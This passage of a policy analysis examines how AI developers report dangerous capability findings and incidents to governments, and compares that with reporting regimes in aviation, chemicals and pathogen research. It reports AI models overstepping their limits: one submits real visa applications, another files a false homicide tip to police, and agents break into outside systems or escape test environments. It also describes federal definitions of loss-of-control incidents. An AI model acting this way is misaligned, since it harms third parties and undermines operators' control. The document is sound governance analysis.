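US law can also restrict whom a developer may tell. Many leading biosecurity experts who test American models are Canadian, British or European. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that sharing certain biological information with them can count as an export, under the same principle that denied Anthropic's foreign employees access to Fable in June 2026.

The Commerce Department controls unpublished information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department controls information about biological agents designed or modified for military use. Both exempt various kinds of public information, but a company's confidential test results generally don't qualify. Commerce lets companies share much of the information it controls without a licence if the recipient comes from one of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which cooperate against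 the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department has hardly any comparable exemptions.

An export licence can take a month or more, while companies under competitive pressure want to finish testing within weeks. They can delay the launch, exclude foreign experts or risk heavy penalties. They can also test less, so officials would receive fewer findings. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and requested a general authorisation for tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

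These rules could complicate reporting to foreign governments too. A detailed report to the AI Office might contain controlled information, so a developer might need a US licence before sending everything EU officials want. The Commerce Department has a conditional exception for some foreign agencies that work on biodefence or on preventing the spread of weapons, but State Department rules would still require authorisation for military biological information. A report containing only scores and a description of the safeguards would be much less likely to cause difficulty.

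Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep the export controls, which also give developers a reason to test, because a developer could be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gave controlled information to foreign users. They recommend clearer guidance, faster licensing and a narrow safe harbour for approved organisations working with foreign specialists from low-risk countries. Those organisations would have to screen their staff and keep records of their evaluations for the government to review. The records would give officials a new source of evidence in return for making the tests easier to run.

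### The danger of the report itself leaking

Some biological findings are too sensitive even for a system card. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They worked in a secure environment, and nobody shared details outside the testing group. OpenAI published only their general verdict, that the model was weak at coming up with new biological threats. Turner (2026) quotes the company's explanation in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*: publishing specific findings could itself be a safety risk.

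The secrecy was reasonable, but it left outsiders unable to check the verdict. If OpenAI followed its rule strictly, officials outside the group did not get the details either. A government could reduce the risk by sending cleared specialists to read such material at the company instead of keeping its own copy.

Security concerns do not explain every omission from companies' reports. Ho and Berg note that developers often leave out harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores, how testers tried to bring out a model's full ability, and who did the red-teaming. In the hypothetical trial, the company could tell officials that 12 of 30 people succeeded with the model and 3 of 30 without it, and describe how it had dealt with refusals, without including any laboratory instructions. The model's name would still be sensitive, because a thief could learn from it which weights were worth stealing.

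### The joint appeal of June 2026

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter about biological weapons, which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organise. The full letter, published as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), contains no request for any duty on AI developers. Semafor reported that the signatories had called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create such weapons, which might suggest that they wanted new duties for their own companies.

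The signatories wanted Congress to require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. DNA providers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat back to its source. Many of the largest already do this voluntarily.

The proposal has merit whatever one thinks about AI. The letter acknowledges that evidence of AI's current danger is mixed, and notes that scientists and governments have supported screening for decades. Executives of several DNA companies also signed it, so the AI companies were not simply imposing an unwanted burden on another industry. Screening could also stop an attacker who used a model that no developer had reported.

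But screening works only when someone places an order. Officials would not learn from it in February that a model due for release in June had helped 12 of 30 novices succeed. The letter doesn't mention a duty to report such findings, so it can't serve as evidence that the heads of the leading AI companies supported one. Its signatories don't necessarily oppose such a duty, since they may have kept to a subject on which people with very different views of AI could agree.

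## What happened to companies and employees that reported in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken several unrequested actions during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure.

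The other widely reported case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models (Entrepreneur, *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*). On July 18, during a test on randomly chosen websites, the model reached a page where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It submitted a message claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. A filter marked the message as spam, so no investigator received it.

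Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that Anthropic had told its model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences, but had not explicitly forbidden it to submit forms. The company said the effects were limited, but warned that the same behaviour could do much more damage as models improve. It told the White House and every agency involved, and plans to report new cases as it finds them.

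*Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so a strict one could have shortened the delay by nine days at most, far less than better monitoring could have.

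Other developers were slow too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* notes that OpenAI told Australia about its agents' breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

California's SB 53 probably did not require reporting either the visa applications or the false tip. Nobody was hurt, and the tip deceived the police, while the law covers only deception of the developer. California officials have said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

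### The demand from the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, a few days after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Trump had told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the group deals with AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it.

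The Force's first major statement was a response to Anthropic's disclosures. It said that AI developers had to report incidents immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement. The Force also said that notification was not optional and that it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Clayton demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic, which had itself reported the incidents to the government.

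The statement included no penalties, and the Force does not appear to have the power to create a legal duty to report. That would take an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has already authorized to make one. Clayton seemed to accept that developers have no general duty to report when he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

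Clayton also told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. But failing to mention an odd test result is not automatically a crime or a deceptive business practice. Companies still had reason to take the demand seriously, because the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June.

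### Control incidents and near misses

On October 16, a week after the Force's demand, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives voluntary advice on handling such events. NIST's contribution came from CAISI, which had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

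They define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator has imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

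This definition is much broader than California's because it requires no injury, deception or link to a catastrophe. It also covers "implicit" policies, so Anthropic would struggle to argue that the false tip was allowed because nobody had banned submitting forms. The tip might still fall outside the definition if it was not "significant". The agencies want companies to score incidents by severity, but have left a common scale for future work.

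The definition excludes anything a model does because someone tricked it, so a user who talks a chatbot into writing attack code has not caused a control incident. The Force's plans for a reporting process are broader and mention "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards). The table shows how both apply to some typical cases.

| Event | In the agencies' definitions | In the Force's planned process |
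|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes its test environment and enters another company's systems without instructions | Control incident | Covered as a hack or breach |
| An agent starts to escape and staff stop it in time | Near miss | Perhaps, as another issue |
| A user gets around a model's safeguards and obtains attack code | Neither | Covered as a jailbreak |
| A test shows that a model gives novices substantial help with growing a virus | Neither | Perhaps, as another issue |

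In the last case the model did what its testers asked, so there was no loss of control. A developer could follow the agencies' advice fully without ever telling them about the virus result.

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what a company should do after an incident under these practices. The company should keep tamper-resistant logs so that investigators can reconstruct what the agents did, and notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised. After making any legally required reports, it should voluntarily report incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, explaining the agent's behaviour as well as the damage to computer systems. Such a report would be far more useful than the brief summary that California requires.

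A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar that the advice is written for developers and does little for their victims. About half of the roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and by the co-founder's count there were probably more than 80 incidents in all. The criticism is partly fair. The advice does include notifying victims, but it is voluntary, and victims cannot make a developer follow it.

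In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent failures on faulty testing environments that long-established security standards could have prevented. Thallam also suggests that Congress could make incident reporting mandatory. If Thallam is right about the cause, detailed reports should help quickly, because many companies may be making the same simple mistakes.

### The reporting process so far

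At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, in charge of a committee on reporting and response. The committee's tasks include developing protocols for companies to give the government early warnings and regular notifications. A month later, Michael was still discussing the protocols with the companies. Until they are ready, developers can report through the agencies' voluntary channels or their existing government contacts.

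The Force was set up for 120 days (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so its recommendations are due in February 2027. NIST is also revising its main incident-response guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may write a separate part about AI systems that cause harm through misuse or malfunction, since a technically secure system can still do damage.

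Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, said officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards, while officials kept the power to check. The companies have agreed to hire such auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee overseeing the checks is due to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. But if auditors report only to boards, officials will learn about a problem only when a company tells them or when they ask.

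### The FTC's subpoenas

While the Force was asking companies for more information, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun in the summer, so Anthropic's October disclosures cannot have caused it. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

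Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs models.

Unlike the Force's demand, a subpoena is legally enforceable, so a company that receives one can't decide for itself which incidents to disclose. But the FTC has to know roughly what to ask for, and it was acting under its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A biological test result that a company had never mentioned to customers would be an odd subject for such a case, unless the company had made misleading claims about the model's safety.

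The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Force and runs its committee on law enforcement and responsibility. Michael's committee, also part of the Force, is asking companies for early warnings while the FTC investigates two of them. A careful company lawyer would want to know whether a report to Michael's committee could reach the FTC.

### When a report becomes evidence

Hoefer explains why more useful reports are riskier for the company that files them. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. People trying to prevent the next incident need these details, but so do plaintiffs and prosecutors trying to prove that the company was careless. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies on the company's own admissions about losing control of its agents.

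The federal practices make this problem harder to avoid. They call for detailed logs and a written account of each incident but do not address legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. National Law Review's article advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. It also predicts that courts will treat the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable behaviour, so ignoring them could also put a company at a disadvantage.

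Disclosure also invites further questions. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about the three intrusions the company had disclosed in July. The letter asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23, which the office said Anthropic's first reply had not addressed. It also asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs, as OpenAI had, until an outside review was complete. Anthropic would have avoided these questions if it had not disclosed the intrusions, but Congress and the companies its models had broken into would have known less.

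The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5 to coordinate criminal and civil cases and serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). On December 3 it announced guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Prosecutors generally treat a good compliance programme as a reason for leniency, so the guidance could encourage companies to set up internal reporting, but it could also encourage them to word the reports very carefully.

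The argument for enforcement is that nobody should believe a company's safety statements if it faces no penalty for false ones. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that developers could not be trusted completely to tell the public how safe their models are (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan noted that companies often run models internally without the usual safeguards, so the test results they publish may not reflect how they use the models. Grossman's economic model of disclosure assumes that sellers cannot lie. If the FTC punished false claims about safeguards, honest companies' claims would become more believable.

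Both arguments can be right because penalties for concealment encourage reporting, while penalties for the underlying failure discourage it. In the earlier hypothetical example, where reporting costs a developer $100 million and a concealed finding has a 20% chance of coming out, the fine for concealment must be at least $400 million to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose officials also sue over the underlying failure whenever they learn of it, which costs the developer another $50 million. The necessary fine rises to $600 million because reporting now costs more. If officials drop that lawsuit for companies that come forward, the necessary fine falls to $350 million.

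In practice, it is hard to penalise a company for misleading claims without also penalising it for reporting. Suppose a company tells customers that it closely monitors its tests, then reports an incident that it missed for ten weeks. The report could be the best evidence that the earlier claim was misleading. If the FTC overlooks the claim, other companies can exaggerate too, but if it brings a case, it penalises the company that reported the incident.

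### The offer of relief in November

After threatening companies with unspecified consequences a month earlier, the Force changed its approach in mid-November. Citing Bloomberg, Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reported that the Force had urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. An official said that the agencies' existing standards might be outdated and could deter companies from sharing important information.

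Accounts differ on who would benefit from liability relief. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. That would protect a victim such as Hugging Face, which already had strong reasons to report. Relief would change incentives much more if it covered the developer whose agents carried out the attack.

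Relief also has to depend on reporting. If agencies are equally lenient with every company that has had an incident, a company gains nothing by reporting, and the necessary fine in the example returns to $400 million. Pilots who report their own mistakes under the US aviation system have a written promise of immunity from certain penalties. The Force has only made a recommendation, which agencies may ignore and which does not bind California's attorney general or private plaintiffs, so a company that reports in good faith could still face a lawsuit based on its report.

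### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Officials can also learn about dangers from a company's employees, if they are willing to risk their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

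OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

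The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still tell the evaluator something the company wanted to keep confidential. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the three broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used a vague one against people it found inconvenient.

Colleagues who do the same work also have to guess exactly what the three did wrong, so their safest response is to tell evaluators less and ask permission more often. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators, even if it never discusses the individual cases.

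### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53 gives risk staff special protection for what they tell the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but not for what they tell an outside evaluator such as METR. A safety researcher who sends METR an alarming test result is therefore less protected than one who sends it to the state, even though METR may be much better able to understand it.

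Federal law protects employees who report problems mainly when those problems involve investors. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report suspected securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud. An employee could use these laws if a developer had lied to shareholders about a model's safety, but they would be of little use if the company had kept quiet about a biological finding without telling investors anything false.

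EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They help most when a developer has failed to do something it was required to do. An employee who learns of a biological finding months before the Model Report is due may have no breach to report.

Unlike a notification duty, whistleblowers can tell officials which documents to ask for. But they are an unreliable source, because somebody has to notice the problem, understand it and accept the personal risk of reporting it.

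### Evaluators inside the companies

In the weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that outsiders would have regular access to their work. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, came first, on October 15. The company gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

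In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The agreement with METR came roughly five weeks after OpenAI fired the three researchers, so the company was still working with METR despite whatever went wrong in the researchers' contacts with it.

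This kind of access addresses two of the main weaknesses in reporting. Evaluators who see internal models can find capabilities the company hasn't tested for and may notice an incident it has missed. They also make concealment riskier, because a company can't easily hide a finding from people in the building.

A bank examiner works for the regulator, has legal powers and reports what the bank gets wrong to the government. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them, so comparing them to bank examiners is misleading in this important respect. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act place reporting duties on developers, so an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability has no duty under those laws to warn anyone.

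A right to publish only partly makes up for this, because officials see the published report only after redactions and any delay. The redactions are most likely to remove biological details, which a government would need to prepare countermeasures. An agreement could solve the problem by letting evaluators send an unredacted version to a named agency, with the same security precautions that the company uses.

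### Whether developers became more willing to deal with officials

Companies documented more cooperation in autumn 2026 than they had a year earlier. They signed the White House accord, agreed to hire auditors, let evaluators in and disclosed dozens of incidents. Anthropic said it would keep reporting new cases.

The Force's demand can't explain most of this, because the run of disclosures began in July, after Hugging Face had exposed the attack on its systems, and the Force did not exist until October. Companies had political reasons to cooperate even earlier. Developers were working with the White House in May partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A company that cooperates for that reason will want to appear open, but it may still withhold what would harm it most.

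OpenAI also showed some reluctance to disclose, giving California's attorney general mostly public or redacted material even under subpoena. The three researchers lost their jobs, whatever the reason. The wider chilling effect they described is still only a fear, as is Hoefer's that companies will write reports with a courtroom in mind. The official who spoke to Bloomberg evidently thought the threat of enforcement was deterring companies, but did not name one that had withheld a report because of it.

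Anthropic's October disclosures are the best evidence of candour, because the company might well have escaped detection if it had stayed silent. The false tip was anonymous and sat in a spam folder, the State Department had not processed the visa applications, and nobody outside Anthropic is known to have connected either to the company before it reported them. By contrast, Hugging Face had detected its intruders before OpenAI came forward, and independent researchers had traced the attack on RubyGems.

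After the company reported the incidents, the police rebuked it and the White House publicly issued a stern demand, but it faced no known penalty for those incidents. Other companies may be willing to accept similar consequences for admitting a mistake that did almost no harm. The case is much weaker evidence about whether they would report a biological finding that could keep their best model off the market.

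## Reporting duties in aviation, chemicals and pathogen research

Reporting duties for AI developers are too new to show whether companies will hand over findings that nobody else has noticed. US regulators have much longer experience with other industries. Pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence since 1976, and chemical companies have had to report evidence of danger since 1977. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens have worked under two systems at once, one that relied on them and their funders to identify risky projects and another that sends inspectors.

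### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report near misses, but many did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

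NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and open to pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Its staff remove identifying details from each report and send the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the agency learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.

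The offer appeals most to pilots who expect their mistakes to be discovered. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that controllers may have seen it on radar. Filing a report takes little time and removes the main penalty, so the pilot has good reason to file even if discovery is unlikely.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to design a similar system for AI, says this approach has significantly improved aviation's safety culture, citing a NASA report by Linda Connell, who directed the system. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also got better aircraft, navigation and collision warnings, and the reporting system began nationwide, so there was no comparison group. The report counts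 don't measure how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to report and the system's offer of immunity attracts those who fear a penalty.

The system is therefore good evidence that confidentiality and limited immunity can persuade people to admit mistakes, but weaker evidence that their reports prevent accidents. The immunity also protects individuals, not companies. A pilot's report does not ground the airline's newest aircraft, whereas a developer that reports a dangerous capability might have to withhold its best model. A similar system could work well for engineers reporting near misses, but it would do much less to persuade their employers to report dangerous capabilities.

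### A duty that begins with knowledge

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act is the closest parallel to a duty to report capability findings, because it applies when a company learns of a chemical's danger, even if the chemical has not hurt anyone. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the provision addressed a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose what they knew about chemicals such as vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

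A company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about new information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that the information need not prove the risk, and usually doesn't. A company should weigh how serious the effect is against how likely it is, and the more serious the effect, the less the company may rely on low exposure to justify not reporting. The company may not consider the chemical's economic benefits.

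Some findings are so serious that companies should consider them for immediate reporting without further evaluation. These include a statistically or biologically significant increase in tumours or birth defects in an animal study, and serious toxic effects of a chemical still in research and development, even if the company believes nobody is exposed to it.

A comparable rule for AI would cover alarming test results from unreleased models, which the Californian and European laws handle badly. The EPA now interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. In the earlier hypothetical, where a trial with novices ends on February 1, officials would receive the result by March 3 under a 30-day deadline, 90 days before the EU's Model Report was due.

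Section 8(e) does not require anyone to test a chemical, however, and a company that has never tested one usually has little to report. EPA notes in the 2026 edition of *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* that nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity testing.

### What companies sent when EPA capped the penalties

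By 1990 EPA had found in several enforcement cases that companies were not complying with the reporting rules. Some were dismissing alarming results after weighing them against other evidence. Companies complained that the penalties were so high that they discouraged anyone from searching old files for studies that should have been reported. The companies had an obvious interest in lower penalties, but their complaint is plausible, because a company that searched its files would be creating a list of its own violations.

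In February 1991 EPA offered companies a one-time programme with fixed payments for late reports. A company that joined would review its files and pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each overdue study of any other kind, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA would settle all civil claims over the late reports. A senior company official had to certify the final list of studies. EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

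The terms encouraged companies to submit studies they were unsure they had to report. If a company decided that a study was not reportable and EPA later disagreed, the ordinary penalties applied. Submitting the study cost at most $6,000, unless it concerned humans, and nothing once the company had reached the cap. At $6,000 each, a company reached the cap with its 167th study. A company with 500 overdue studies would therefore pay the same as one with 167, so it had no financial reason to hold back the other 333.

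Altogether, 123 companies joined the programme. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2017) attributes about 10,500 submissions to it, or roughly 85 per company. That was more than half of the 20,070 initial notices the agency received between 1977 and November 2015. EPA (2008) put the normal number in the mid-2000s at about 200 a year, a rate at which the programme's submissions would have taken more than fifty years to arrive.

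The 10,500 submissions are strong evidence that companies can leave many findings unreported for years despite a legal duty and heavy penalties. It is less clear how much the cap on penalties contributed to the response, because EPA threatened tougher enforcement at the same time. Some submissions may also have been studies that companies did not have to report but included to be safe. EPA's count does not show how many revealed a serious danger.

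EPA later made a similar arrangement with a single company. According to the agency's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, Hewlett-Packard settled a 1998 complaint for $112,750 and agreed to audit its other facilities, with its liability for any violations it found capped at $600,000. The audit found enough TSCA violations that the company paid the full $600,000.

A government could make AI developers the same offer when a reporting duty begins, with modest fines for old capability findings they report and much larger fines for any that officials later discover. But a cap on fines would not limit what a developer loses through restrictions on its model. Most of the overdue chemical studies were also old, and the companies had already sold many of the products. A developer would be more reluctant to report a finding about a model that has yet to earn any money.

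### Reports that EPA used, and reports that it put away

Section 8(e) has produced at least one important warning. In 1999 EPA began investigating PFOS, an industrial chemical, because of studies submitted under the section. The studies showed it was toxic to animals, widespread in the blood of people and wildlife, and persistent in the environment. The US manufacturer phased it out voluntarily. In 2002 EPA issued a rule requiring companies to give 90 days' notice before they resumed making or importing 13 related chemicals.

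The duty worked less well for PFOA, a chemical from the same family. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty to settle EPA's claims that the company had withheld information for years, including evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The duty to report had been in force the whole time, but EPA learned of this evidence from a lawyer representing people who lived near a DuPont plant.

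EPA now receives about 552 notices a year from some 35 companies, and had received a total of 25,222 by mid-December 2025. It quickly screens every notice, but a notice does not automatically lead to a full risk assessment or any other action. EPA expects its staff to spend about 4,000 hours a year on the notices and a handful of voluntary submissions, or roughly seven hours on each. Companies spend about 50 hours preparing each notice.

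An agency can also receive reports without publishing them or making them easy for its staff to use. The Intercept (2021) found that EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since January 2019 but had posted only one on its public website, compared with 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. PEER, a group that represents environmental whistleblowers, said the reports were not in an easily searchable internal database either, which made it difficult for EPA scientists to use them when assessing the same chemicals. A notification duty for AI could fail in the same way if nobody at the receiving agency had time to read the reports or the authority to pass them on.

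### Why leniency mostly brought in minor violations

In 1995 EPA introduced a broader self-disclosure policy, usually called the Audit Policy, for violations of environmental law in general. EPA fines have two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and one that recovers whatever the company gained from it. The policy waives the whole first part if a company finds the violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly (within 21 days, under the 2000 revision), corrects it within 60 days and cooperates. If the company found the violation some other way, the policy reduces the first part by 75%. Repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm don't qualify.

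EPA pointed to the number of disclosures as proof of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 self-disclosed violations from 1994 to 1999 with violations that EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17.0% of those EPA found. In one set of 600 disclosed violations, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

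A paperwork violation can be serious, as when a company withholds a toxicity study, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines EPA proposed before any reduction. The fines suggested that the disclosed violations were also less severe. The comparison can't show what companies found and didn't report, but it is a good reason not to judge a safe harbour by the number of reports it attracts.

The Audit Policy's terms may explain much of this result. It excludes potentially serious harm, leaves part of the fine in place and is only a guideline for officials, so a company with a major problem can't be sure what will happen if it reports it. The 1991 programme covered the most alarming studies, and companies knew the maximum cost in advance. The liability relief that the Super Intelligence Force proposed is closer to the Audit Policy, because it does not bind officials either.

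Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves under the policy later had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects appeared only at facilities that already had clean records. Those with a history of violations did not clearly improve, and regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of them.

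*The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007), which used data on hazardous waste, also found that facilities faced fewer inspections after disclosing. But facilities with poor records benefited more, the reverse of what Toffel and Short found under the Clean Air Act. If poor performers can reduce scrutiny by confessing a few minor violations, disclosure may help them hide larger problems. These conflicting findings are a good reason for AI regulators not to promise fewer inspections to every developer that reports.

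In a separate analysis, Toffel and Short found that facilities were more likely to disclose if officials had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer attention. The hazardous-waste data show the same pattern for frequent inspections. State laws granting immunity seemed to increase disclosure somewhat, but laws that kept audit documents out of court had no detectable effect. But some research on companies' use of the policy has found no link with inspections or enforcement. These findings are all statistical associations, and regulators do not choose which sites to inspect at random.

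On balance, the studies support the prediction from economic models that leniency for self-reporting works best when a company expects officials to find out anyway. For AI, that would mean giving a body such as CAISI or the AI Office enough staff and access to test models itself. A developer deciding whether to report a result would then have to consider that officials might soon run the same biology test.

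### Pathogen experiments that researchers had to identify

From 2017, a US policy required extra review of federally funded experiments that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or deadly. Scientists described their plans in grant applications, and the funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided whether to refer a project to a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services. The committee reviewed three projects in about the first four years.

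Few biologists do this kind of work, and some may have avoided it to escape the process, so the small number does not by itself show that anyone evaded review. But the people making the first decision had reasons not to refer a project, since a referral could delay the scientist's work and embarrass the agency that wanted to fund it. They also had a lot of room for judgement, because the policy covered work "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the policy gave no standard for interpreting that phrase.

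The best-known dispute concerns bat coronavirus research that NIH funded through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and that was done partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the work did not need the committee's review, but told EcoHealth to report immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in a 2018 progress report and that NIH was misreading the growth data. According to NIH, the viruses in the experiment could not have become the virus that causes COVID-19 because they were too distantly related to it.

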